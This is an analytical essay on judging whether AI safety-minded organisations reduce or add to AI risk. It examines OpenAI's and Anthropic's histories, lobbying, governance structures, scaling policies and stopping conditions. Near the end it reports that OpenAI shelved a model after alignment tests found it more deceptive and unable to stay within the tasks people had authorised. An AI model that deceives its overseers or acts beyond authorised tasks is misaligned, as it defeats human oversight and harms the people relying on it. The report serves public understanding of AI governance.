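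Philosophers call the general problem *cluelessness*. Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that most unpredictable consequences needn't worry anyone. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which could change which children they conceive and perhaps produce a future dictator. But refusing to help is just as likely to produce one, so the two possibilities cancel out in expectation.

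Greaves thinks the problem is real when there are serious reasons to expect both good and bad side effects and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that distributes bed nets. Saving children from malaria probably changes the size of the population, and there are substantial arguments both for and against a larger population. The arguments on the two sides are not symmetrical, so assigning 50% to each would be arbitrary. AI safety research that also makes products more attractive raises much the same problem.

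One response, which Greaves explores tentatively, is to use a range of probabilities instead of one. Suppose an assessor can only narrow the nonprofit's chance of disaster to between 0.5% and 3%. Its average effect then lies between −0.11 and +0.14 in a million. Under a permissive rule, an option is acceptable unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range, so the founder may start the nonprofit or not. Under a strict rule, an option is unacceptable if an alternative is better at even one probability in the range, so both choices are unacceptable. Neither rule helps the founder decide. Greaves allows that a sceptic may be right to pick a single probability and calculate as usual, but doing so makes the answer look more certain than it is.

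Friederich's analysis distinguishes *sensitive* causes, which have their effect only if many other circumstances are right, from *insensitive* ones, which would have it in most circumstances. Preventing thieves from copying a dangerous model should help in most plausible futures. Publishing a frightening result so that it alarms a minister, who then supports a good treaty, works only if every step goes as planned. This distinction is more useful to an assessor than Greaves's suggestion, which Friederich notes, to choose projects that aim at the long term from the start. Organisations that try to prevent an AI catastrophe already do this, and it hasn't shown whether they are helping.

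### What an assessor can still do

An assessor who can't estimate the total can often find which input determines whether it is positive or negative. Halyard breaks even at 20 days of acceleration, and the estimates ranged from two to 66 days, so acceleration is worth investigating further. If every reasonable estimate had been below 20 days, more work on it would not have changed the verdict. The same check on v might show that the verdict depends on how soon dangerous AI will arrive. In that case, two people who disagree about Halyard should discuss timelines rather than Halyard's character.

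It also helps to find people who considered the same project and decided against it. They are easy to miss because they have no organisation to promote. If five informed people estimate the project's effect separately, the middle estimate is much safer to use than the founder's. A funder who still can't tell whether the project would help can first pay for a small, reversible part of it, if that part would help answer the question.

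Comparing two versions of an organisation is usually easier than comparing the organisation with a world without it, because most of the unknowns are the same in both versions. Suppose Halyard is deciding whether to publish a training method that would bring dangerous AI forward by five days and do almost nothing for safety research. Publication would add about 0.01 points to the risk. If the 25 days in Halyard's estimate already include these five, keeping the method private would bring its total from +0.01 to roughly zero. Halyard's managers can decide this without knowing whether the company should have been founded.

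## Judging two real cases: OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic both began with the stated aim of making advanced AI safe, and both now build frontier models. Nobody knows what figures to put in Halyard's table for either. But an assessor can check some of what supporters and critics say, such as whether Anthropic held models back and which laws it supported.

Few of the best-informed sources are neutral. Carlsmith and Karnofsky both work at Anthropic. Karnofsky is also married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and once sat on OpenAI's board. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI and now sits on the board of the foundation that controls it. These ties give them knowledge that outsiders lack, but also reasons to think well of the companies.

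### OpenAI as a nonprofit

OpenAI's founders started it as a nonprofit in 2015 because they wanted to remain "unencumbered by profit incentives", a phrase quoted by the Future of Life Institute. Even without investors to please, OpenAI was far from idle. In March 2017, two years before it had a for-profit arm, Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) described most of OpenAI's work as advancing the state of the art in AI.

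This counts against both Orr's claim that new nonprofits tend to achieve nothing and Woods's claim that they at least do no harm. OpenAI's researchers wanted to build more capable models because they were ambitious and because some of them thought safety research required such models. They could have had the same motives in any kind of organisation.

OpenAI's research cost more as its models grew larger, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise the money. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control of the company. In November 2023 it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he soon returned and most of the directors left.

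In December 2024, OpenAI proposed ending its nonprofit's control of the company. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that the company had recently raised $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it restructured. Opponents asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene, and OpenAI abandoned the plan in May 2025.

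OpenAI completed a different restructuring on 28 October 2025. Microsoft received 27% of the company, worth around $135 billion according to Fortune (2025). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26%, and employees and other investors own the rest. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, announced that the Foundation still controls the company, which is now a public benefit corporation. The Foundation can appoint the company's whole board despite its minority stake. Gioino's claim that the nonprofit gave up 74% of its control therefore confuses owning shares with choosing directors.

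The stake gives the Foundation a new conflict of interest. The Foundation plans to spend an initial $25 billion on health and on technical work to make society more resilient to AI, and Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, writes that the Foundation will have more to spend if the company does well. Its shares were worth about $130 billion at the time. If a delayed model cut the company's value by a fifth, the Foundation would lose about $26 billion, more than the cost of that programme. Its directors therefore share some of other shareholders' reasons for wanting the next model released.

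Christiano's appointment is some evidence that the Foundation will take the danger seriously anyway. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he has joined its safety and security committee, which also oversees the company. He can attend the company's board meetings but can't vote in them.

OpenAI's changing mission statement is weaker evidence. Gioino compared nine years of its tax filings and found six different wordings. The filing for 2024 dropped all mention of safety and the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had appeared in every earlier version. The change is consistent with mission drift, but OpenAI still mentions safety when it describes its mission online. An assessor would learn more from what the company does when a test goes badly.

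### What OpenAI changed at its rivals

To estimate OpenAI's counterfactual effect, an assessor has to ask how soon another company would have built something like ChatGPT. Google's researchers had invented the transformer, the design GPT models are built on. After GPT-3 came out, the head of Google's research division reportedly urged colleagues to pool their computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders didn't agree until ChatGPT alarmed them. Researchers at Facebook asked for resources to build large language models, but their managers showed little interest. DeepMind, however, did move resources into language models after GPT-3.

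Several companies changed their plans because of what OpenAI released. One critic of OpenAI's early safety researchers guesses that the organisation brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. The researchers at Google and Facebook might have won their arguments eventually, but they made them after seeing GPT-3, so nobody can say when they would have started without it.

A chatbot that arrives three years early doesn't necessarily bring dangerous AI forward by three years. In Manheim's imagined history, AI development starts later and then catches up quickly because chips have become cheaper. Karnofsky says in his interview with 80,000 Hours that delay was worth less ten years ago, because people weren't doing very much with the extra time. Both arguments lower the estimate of OpenAI's harm, but neither shows that OpenAI did no harm.

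The verdict also depends on who would have led the field instead. Karnofsky said that a company doing similar work in OpenAI's place would probably have been less interested in the risks. Another writer, who thinks founding OpenAI was a mistake, would prefer Google's parent company in charge because it has better security and less commercial need for rapid progress. If Google was the likely alternative, OpenAI deserves little credit for being more careful than a hypothetical reckless company. Founding OpenAI probably accelerated AI by much more than Halyard's 25 days, so its supporters need to show an equally large benefit to offset this.

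### The $30 million grant

A donor considering OpenAI in 2017 needed a narrower comparison, because OpenAI already existed. That March, Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million over three years. As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and jointly oversaw its safety and governance work.

Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that only tried to reduce risk. It disclosed that Dario Amodei and Christiano, both then at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It did not discuss whether the grant might speed up dangerous AI.

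Open Philanthropy's main donor later wrote that OpenAI would have started with or without the grant. He thought that without it, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit arm before 2019, or its other backers would have given more. On this account, the grant may have kept OpenAI a pure nonprofit slightly longer.

Another forum user wasn't sure that OpenAI would have done so well without the grant. They compared its research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. If OpenAI had no other money, the $30 million grant would give it a 1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26% chance of at least one success. If it already had $100 million, the grant would raise its chance from 63% to 73%. If it had access to the $1 billion its founders had talked about, it would almost certainly succeed and the grant would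 make no difference. The donor rejected the analogy because, in his experience on the board of another AI laboratory, investors were willing to pay for smaller signs of progress along the way.

OpenAI may have gained more from Open Philanthropy's endorsement than from its money. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI was gaining the approval of a funder known for its concern about AI risk. That could encourage people with the same concern to work there, which might make OpenAI both safer and faster.

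Open Philanthropy had planned to ask whether the partnership led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". The main donor later answered, rather vaguely, that Karnofsky had encouraged the leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to establish what difference one director makes. Karnofsky gave up his board seat because his wife had helped to launch Anthropic. Helen Toner, whom he had supported as his replacement, lost her seat after the board failed to remove Altman. If the grant mainly paid for influence, most of that influence was gone within seven years.

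Karnofsky defended the grant in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He accepted that faster progress is bad if nothing else changes, but thought it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been a negative force. He also judged the grant separately from OpenAI's overall record, because much of the grant's purpose was to take part in early decisions. He did not count it among Open Philanthropy's worse grants. In the 2025 interview he declined to discuss what had happened at OpenAI.

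### How much acceleration is more safety work worth?

One EA Forum user thought the grant to OpenAI was probably the best Open Philanthropy had ever made. A critic replied that it would still be strongly harmful if it had contributed even 0.001% to speeding up the race. The defender answered that making the race 0.001% faster would be an "amazingly good trade" if it also made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment, though he thought the actual speed-up was far greater than 0.001%. The critic then guessed that a 0.1% speed-up would do more harm than a 5% gain in focus would do good, but was unsure enough that a decent argument could reverse that guess.

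Some invented assumptions make their figures easier to compare. Suppose that dangerous AI was ten years away, that each month of acceleration adds 0.06 percentage points to the risk, as for Halyard, and that OpenAI's safety research would remove 0.1 points in total. If 5% more focus produces 5% more of that benefit, the extra focus removes another 0.005 points.

| Speed-up | Acceleration | Risk added | Risk removed by 5% more focus | Net effect |
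|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 53 minutes | 0.00007 points | 0.005 points | Helpful |
| 0.07% | 2.5 days | 0.005 points | 0.005 points | Neutral |
| 0.1% | 3.7 days | 0.007 points | 0.005 points | Slightly harmful |

Both users could therefore be right about their own example. They need an estimate of how much AI was actually accelerated. Surprisingly, the defender conceded that he thought people who joined OpenAI to help the long-term future had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years, and that the money mattered very little by comparison.

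He didn't attribute most of this to the grant, since most of those people would have worked at OpenAI anyway. But if the grant's endorsement caused even 1% of the effect, it brought dangerous AI forward by two to 11 days, and most of that range is past the break-even point in the table. The defender still thought that employing these people was probably good overall, because of their safety research and their influence on the company. To agree with him, an assessor has to believe that they made OpenAI much safer, since making it 5% more focused would not be enough.

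OpenAI's promise in 2023 to spend 20% of its computing power on alignment over four years looked like such a change, and one forum user thought it showed that the grant had been worthwhile. Another pointed out that the 20% was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If OpenAI's computing power grew 4.2-fold each year, in line with the trend for training large models, the same amount would be 0.2 / 4.2⁴, or about 0.06%, of what it had in 2027.

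### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic began in 2021, when Dario Amodei and other researchers left OpenAI after a dispute with its executives. They argued that safety researchers need access to frontier models because some dangers, and some methods of preventing them, appear only in large systems. Carlsmith gives a list of useful things that a company with such models is unusually well placed to do:

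- develop good safety practices and press the rest of the industry to follow them
- carry out alignment research on frontier models and publish it
- show the public and governments when models behave in alarming ways
- switch to using AI for large amounts of safety research at the right time
- argue for good regulation, and for pauses when they are needed.

He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things and that their value outweighs the company's contribution to racing and acceleration, so he prefers a world with Anthropic in it. But he is wary of any argument that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business.

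Some items on the list require little or no access to a company's models. METR already tests models for dangerous abilities, and advocacy groups argue for regulation. Anthropic should get credit only for what it adds, such as experiments on models that nobody else can use, or testimony that a politician believes because it comes from a company with money at stake.

Karnofsky's case rests on what would happen if Anthropic left the race. He thinks many of the people in charge of AI companies don't believe in the danger or don't care about it, so they would welcome Anthropic's departure as a better chance to win. Critics often imagine instead that every company would like to slow down and keeps going only because the others do. Karnofsky expects that if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, mainly because there would be fewer talented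 people to do the work. He would like AI to progress more slowly but thinks slowing it this way would be bad overall.

Karnofsky's interviewer at 80,000 Hours objected that this may have been less true in 2019 or 2021, when the leaders of the few frontier companies were more worried and might have slowed down together. Karnofsky agreed that a withdrawal would have had a larger effect then, but still thought the effect would have been only moderate. The forum user's estimate of six months to three years also covers that earlier period, so the two men may disagree less than it seems from their figures. Even a good argument against closing Anthropic now may do little to justify having founded it.

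Karnofsky's account of rivals is also in some tension with his hopes for influencing them. If they ignore the danger and wouldn't slow down when Anthropic did, it isn't obvious why they would copy its safety measures. He answers that Anthropic can reduce the burden of these measures until rivals have little reason to refuse them, and that companies compete for staff who care about safety. This is plausible for a better filter against misuse, but much less plausible for a three-month delay, whose burden can't be made small.

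Conversely, if critics think rivals watch Anthropic closely enough to speed up whenever it releases a better model, they should also expect some of its good practices to spread.

Karnofsky doesn't think every company has to copy them. If the careful companies control most of the AI systems and computing power, their AIs could help detect and stop dangerous ones, much as police usually keep criminals in check. But this fails if a small group can do irreparable damage, for instance with a biological weapon, before anyone stops it, or if the most reckless company has the best model.

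### Checking Anthropic's record

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began to deploy Claude only when the gap between Claude and public models had narrowed. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the chatbot boom by several months but didn't prevent it.

At least two early investors, including Open Philanthropy's main donor, understood Dario Amodei to have promised that Anthropic would not push the frontier forward. Its early restraint did not last. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic itself said advanced the frontier, and later models have done the same. Some employees have said there was never a formal commitment. Carlsmith thinks the early caution was genuine, since it was costly, and that abandoning a sincere intention is different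 from breaking a promise. That difference matters for judging Amodei's honesty, but it doesn't change the acceleration Anthropic causes now, and supporters shouldn't use the 2022 delay as evidence that the company would delay a model today.

The evidence that rivals have copied Anthropic's safety methods is mixed. Karnofsky mentions three training methods that have spread through the industry. However, one, RLHF, came from work at OpenAI, and developers had commercial reasons to adopt all three. He also mentions Anthropic's classifiers, which make it harder to trick a model into helping with dangerous requests. Anthropic has worked to make them cheap enough for other companies to use, but that shows only that others could adopt them.

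The best-known example is the scaling policy, a company's written plan for which safety measures it will introduce as its models become more capable. Most large developers now have one. Dubach, in *Two Anthropics*, points out that regulatory pressure on the whole industry could explain this just as well as Anthropic's influence. Karnofsky says he developed the idea in 2023 with Christiano and METR, so METR, a nonprofit evaluator, deserves part of any credit. Anthropic could still have helped by showing that a leading company would accept such a policy.

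Anthropic's record on legislation is easier to check. In 2023 Amodei told the US Senate that the law should require testing and auditing of advanced models. A year later, Anthropic asked California's legislators to weaken SB-1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of punishing poor safety practices before any harm occurred. By one critic's count, legislators accepted five of Anthropic's nine requests in full and three in part. Anthropic then wrote to the governor in cautiously favourable terms but did not formally support the bill, which he vetoed.

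In 2025 Amodei argued that state laws should focus narrowly on transparency. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that New York's RAISE Act could expose smaller companies to fines of millions of dollars, although the bill covered only models trained with more than $100 million of computing power. But Anthropic endorsed SB-53, California's lighter law on frontier AI, in September 2025.

The same critic makes more serious accusations about private lobbying in Europe and California, but many of these rely on unnamed sources. The public record alone shows that Anthropic has supported weaker rules than Amodei's testimony suggested. This doesn't show that the laws would have been stronger without Anthropic. The critic concedes that other AI companies behaved much worse over SB-1047, and that Anthropic's letter helped to undermine their claim that the bill would be a disaster. Anthropic may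 have improved the bill's chances compared with a world containing only those other companies, but it may have reduced them compared with a world in which its founders became independent advocates for regulation.

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, which Dubach says led to a court fight, also shows that the company will accept some losses for its principles, though not that it would slow its research if a rival were close behind.

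### Talent and borrowed trust

Anthropic employs a large share of the people who worry most about AI. Carlsmith warns that these researchers may come to think alike or hesitate to criticise the company, and that they might do more good if they were spread among nonprofits, governments and other developers. He adds that a mistake at one company could affect too much of the field at once. He joined anyway, accepting that this made the problem slightly worse, because he thought Anthropic was the best place for his own work on Claude's character.

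Safety-minded employees can also make a company look more trustworthy than it is. Carlsmith explained his reasons partly so that readers wouldn't take his move as a general endorsement. Some critics think this false reassurance is the worst thing Anthropic does. Legislators who believe a responsible company has the problem under control may see less need for a strict law. This effect is plausible, but the critics have no clear example of a legislator who reasoned this way.

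Carlsmith is much more pessimistic about the danger than a typical company recruit. He thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that the technology that companies like Anthropic are building will destroy humanity's future, and a serious chance that Anthropic itself will play an important part in that. He doesn't believe Anthropic or anyone else has an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe. He writes that in a wiser world, nobody would allow any of these companies to build it yet.

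This is consistent with thinking that Anthropic lowers the risk. His estimate is of how dangerous the technology is, not how much Anthropic changes that danger. If the AI industry has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe with Anthropic in it and would have a 25.5% chance without it, then Anthropic is helping. Carlsmith thinks the only good reason to build superintelligence now is that someone else will do it anyway. He also thinks Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race, and wishes he were more confident that it would.

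### Where supporters and critics disagree

Some of the disagreement is about facts, above all how far Anthropic accelerates AI and how much each month changes the risk. Suppose the risk is 25% and Anthropic brings dangerous AI forward by two months. At Halyard's rate of 0.06 points a month, this adds 0.12 points, so Anthropic's safety work and influence would have to remove only about a two-hundredth of the total risk to offset it. In the milder version of Gan's scenario, a month of delay across the industry during takeoff lowers the risk by about 1.3 points. Two months of acceleration would then add 2.6 points, and Anthropic would have to remove about a tenth of the risk. Useful research could plausibly achieve the smaller reduction, but the larger one would probably require an agreement among companies or a law.

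People who expect theoretical breakthroughs to solve alignment value time more than access to the latest models. Those who expect to solve it by experimenting on frontier systems find Anthropic's research much more useful. The two groups can therefore rate the company differently even if they agree on every fact about its past.

Other disagreements are about the comparison world. One forum user guessed that if an average frontier company does 100 units of harm for every dollar it spends, Anthropic does 75. Whether such a company is harmful depends on where its money would have gone. If a share p of each dollar would otherwise have gone to average companies and the rest to something harmless, then

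Anthropic's effect per dollar = 100p − 75

where a positive number means that Anthropic reduces harm. It breaks even if p is 75%. If half of its money would have gone to its rivals, it does 25 units of harm per dollar, and if 90% would have, it does 15 units of good. The user who gave these figures thinks Anthropic makes things worse by adding competition. The same user also sees a significant chance, though below 50%, that it is the most harmful company of all, because its reputation for safety might prevent good regulation.

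The comparison for staff is different because Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so at first they divided an existing group of researchers between two competitors. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, dividing the same resources among more firms makes each firm put more into speed. But if the founders had stayed, they would have kept making OpenAI's models more capable, perhaps under leaders they no longer trusted. Critics who wish the founders had left to campaign against large models are comparing Anthropic with the founders' best alternative rather than their most likely one.

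Supporters and critics also have different values. Karnofsky accepts that it can be wrong to do something that everyone like you should avoid, such as littering. He denies that this applies to AI, because his choice has little connection with what reckless developers choose. That answer won't satisfy someone who thinks it is wrong to help impose a risk of extinction on people who never agreed to it, even if Anthropic makes the risk slightly smaller. Carlsmith partly agrees with this objection, since he thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. But he doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down while the others continue, or that nobody who cares about safety should work there.

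## Guarding against drift and deciding when to stop

Carlsmith thinks Anthropic may have to leave the race. Whether it would do so depends on who could make that decision, who could reverse it and what they would lose. Founders who worry about mission drift try to settle these questions early, while everyone still agrees. They can write a purpose into the company's charter, give outsiders seats on the board, limit investors' power, publish safety rules or name the conditions under which they would stop.

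### Public benefit status

Because the directors of a public benefit corporation must weigh its stated purpose as well as profit, an investor can't easily sue them for delaying a dangerous model. But the status barely helps someone who thinks they released one too soon. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that the public has no right to sue, and that courts don't second-guess directors who decided with care and without a conflict of interest. If the directors of Halyard, the invented developer, read two worrying test reports, discussed them for an afternoon and approved the release, a court would probably accept their decision.

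Weiss (2026) argues in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that directors of ordinary companies already have much the same freedom to be careful as directors of public benefit companies. They can say that an accident would cost shareholders more in the long run than a delay, and courts will rarely disagree. Public benefit status therefore permits caution but does little to require it.

A company can also give up benefit corporation status. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, adopted it in April 2023 and quietly dropped it in May 2024. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation a year later.

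### Apollo Research's mission seats

Apollo Research (2026) announced on 20 January that it was leaving the charity that had housed it and becoming a public benefit corporation. It thought a nonprofit could not supply as much of its research and testing as AI companies wanted. It also thought safety tools were far behind what advanced AI would require, and that it could grow faster with investors' money. It expects AI safety to become a large market and wants to help shape it.

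Investors paid for a new product team at Apollo, separate from the research staff, that builds tools for monitoring AI coding agents. Donors still partly fund Apollo's governance work and some of its research.

Apollo's main safeguard is a pair of "mission seats", the third and sixth seats on its board. The directors who hold them must be independent of the company and its funders, and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The other directors can outvote him two to one on the current three-seat board, and could outvote both mission directors four to two on a board of six. Apollo doesn't explain in its announcement who can dismiss the mission directors or whether any decision needs their consent.

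A director in the minority can still ask for staffing figures, record objections and resign publicly. These powers could matter if Apollo began to drift towards whatever sells, which Hobbhahn has warned can happen to safety companies. Apollo will probably face that temptation, because it plans to start with frontier companies and then adapt its tools for a broader market. A stronger rule would require the mission director's consent before Apollo could change its purpose or cut its research below an agreed share of spending.

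Converting a nonprofit also raises the question of who owns the work that donors paid for. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the nonprofit's intellectual property, and the new company bought it at that price. The nonprofit will spend its remaining money on its original mission, for example by supporting other people who work on evaluations. Apollo had said publicly since 2023 that it might convert, and it says it told foundations the same. This warning to donors may help Apollo avoid the kind of argument that followed the founding of Mechanize. The mission seats are less than a year old, so they don't have much of a record yet.

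### A nonprofit's power to halt a release

The OpenAI Foundation chooses OpenAI's directors and can also stop a model's release. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the Foundation's safety committee can halt a release under an agreement with California's attorney general, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. However, the company's rules give the initial decision to Altman or someone he designates, so the committee has to overrule that decision.

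Outsiders can't easily tell whether it would. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where it is hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, which should help.

The failed dismissal of Altman in 2023 shows how staff can defeat a board that has full legal control. Employees threatened to leave together for Microsoft, and the directors gave way. It is weaker evidence about whether a board could stop a dangerous model, because an independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety, had prompted the dismissal. A board that could show staff an alarming test result might keep many more of them on its side.

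OpenAI can't change its agreement with California unilaterally. But one observer told Fortune (2026) that the company might ask the attorneys general to modify the terms of its restructuring if those terms made it hard to list its shares at a good price.

### Anthropic's trust and the November 2026 listing

Anthropic gave a similar role to its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the trust holds a special class of shares that first let it elect one of five directors, then two, then three. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, serve one-year terms and choose their successors. Since February 2026 the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) adds that Anthropic must warn the trust before certain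 actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

The trust has the right to elect four directors, but it has less power when it fills only three of those seats. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in late October, leaving a board of six, half of whom the trust had chosen. Under the charter in force that month, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could have broken a tie between the trust's directors and the other three unless he had a conflict of interest.

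As Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November, investors bought 1.127 billion of its ordinary shares at $83 each. The listing also created new classes of shares, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three directors |
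| T (one share) | The trust | Elects four directors, with a check on one of them |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Even if all public shareholders vote together, they can't outvote the founders. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the controlling vote. The founders' share lapses once their joint company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

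This protects Anthropic from what the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift". A bidder may offer a high price for a listed company, planning to raise profits by abandoning its social purpose. Each small shareholder may dislike the plan but sell anyway, because one person's refusal won't stop it. Directors who fear such a bid may abandon the purpose first to keep the share price up. Nobody can take over Anthropic in this way while the founders hold their special share and refuse to sell.

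The trust's position is less secure. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by ifeng in October 2026, a board committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for one designated seat, or its removal of that director without cause, and send the decision to a staff vote. If the trust tried to replace this director with someone who would delay a model, the committee could object and the staff could vote to keep the director. The three directors elected by the founders' vote and the one the trust failed to remove could then outvote the trust's other three. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The same rule could also protect a careful director from trustees who had lost interest in safety.

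Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL, explains that Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent but exempts Anthropic because the trust controls most of the board.

The trustees in October were a global health leader, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the head of a national security think tank and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look suited to good governance, not AI safety. Weiss sees a general problem with outsiders, who have fewer conflicts of interest than founders but know less about the product and may fail to notice a danger. One law professor told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring decisions about risky releases to go to Anthropic's board. The trust may therefore have to work indirectly, by choosing directors who insist on being consulted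 about such releases.

Before the listing, Fortune reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust. loops found no such power in the company's charter at the time and supposed it was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hadn't published. Anyone who wants to count the trust as a safeguard should read that agreement first.

### Pressure from staff, founders and suppliers

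*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against the wrong people. They weakened ordinary shareholders but left power with "superstakeholders", meaning staff, founders and suppliers who also own a share of future profits. An AI company can easily replace an unhappy shareholder but not its best researchers or its chip supplier, both of whom gain if it grows quickly.

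When Anthropic listed its shares, some of its suppliers became larger owners. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that seven companies bought $26 billion of shares in a private sale alongside the listing, and that five of them already sell chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. Their new shares carry no general vote, but their contracts give them other rights. AMD, for instance, will pay for up to $2.5 billion more in shares as Anthropic deploys AMD's chips, so a pause that delayed deployment would also delay the money. Zinner points out that having such rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to apply pressure.

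Founders have money at stake too. Each Anthropic founder holds about 240 million shares, worth $19.9 billion at the offer price. They have pledged to give away 80%, which would leave each with about $4 billion. If a long delay cut the share price by a fifth, each founder would lose $0.8 billion and the causes they support would lose $3.2 billion. The pledge greatly weakens their selfish reason to hurry, but they still have a charitable reason to avoid delay.

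Weiss is critical of limits on investors' profits, such as OpenAI's former cap. He argues that large technology companies often invest to gain early access to technology or to sell their own services, and a cap doesn't limit either benefit. An investor near the cap also has little to gain from the company's long-term value, so they have less reason to accept a costly precaution today. In a summary for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, he suggests that these structures may work better as publicity than as restraints, and warns that they could make it harder for less famous startups to raise money and hire.

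The critics' argument has a gap, because staff don't always push towards profit. Employees who could force a chief executive's return could also refuse to work on a release they thought was dangerous, and Anthropic's staff now have a formal vote in some disputes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* itself cites research on European companies owned by foundations, which have done fairly well financially and seem socially valuable. These companies do best when the foundation's directors keep some distance from managers and think of themselves as owners, though trustees with one-year terms may find that difficult. Weiss doesn't claim to judge OpenAI or Anthropic, since two companies are too small a sample. His strongest point is that an assessor should ask who could make the company fail by walking away, as well as who has the votes.

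### Safety policies that companies can rewrite

A scaling policy is the easiest of these devices to override, because the company that wrote it can revise it. Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy, in 2023, to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' abilities. Later versions removed a promise to define the next level of safeguards before training models at the current one, and narrowed the protection against insiders stealing a model. One critic complains that Anthropic did little to publicise such changes.

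The third version, published in February 2026, no longer committed Anthropic to stopping on its own. It separated what the company would do alone from what it thought every developer should do. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models while competitors raced ahead.

OpenAI gave itself a similar exception in April 2025. Its revised Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its own protections stronger than the rival's.

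These reasons are good if the least careful company determines the danger, but much weaker if the danger comes from the company's own model, since a rival's recklessness doesn't make that model safer. A promise that lapses when competition becomes intense also fails when people most need it. Companies do have to revise their policies as they learn which tests work, so a change is not proof of drift. The timing of a change is more informative. A company may have learned something if it relaxes a rule a year before the rule matters, but if it does so a week before a model would break the rule, it has probably given the model priority.

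### Holding back a model or closing a project

Two well-known conditions for stopping are too vague to use. OpenAI's charter says it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shared its values and was close to building AGI, and would help it instead, but OpenAI decides whether a rival meets that description. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that if AI proved too hard to make safe, it would sound the alarm so that the world could prevent the technology's development. Critics have faulted Anthropic for never explaining what evidence would persuade it.

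Some organisations have stopped projects without such a rule. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, closed its shared offices in Berkeley in March 2023, after about a year and a half. The offices had served people working on catastrophic risks, and one reason for closing them was doubt about whether that community was doing good. One of Lightcone's leaders regretted the community's part in founding the leading AI companies, though he was very uncertain about this. Nobody has measured what the closure achieved, but it shows that people can close a popular project because it might be supporting harmful work, without waiting for proof or for the money to run out.

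A frontier developer gives up far more by holding back a finished product. On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised. The decision provides the kind of evidence the conflict test requires, but only about releases. OpenAI kept developing models and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so shelving the earlier model may not have slowed its research much.

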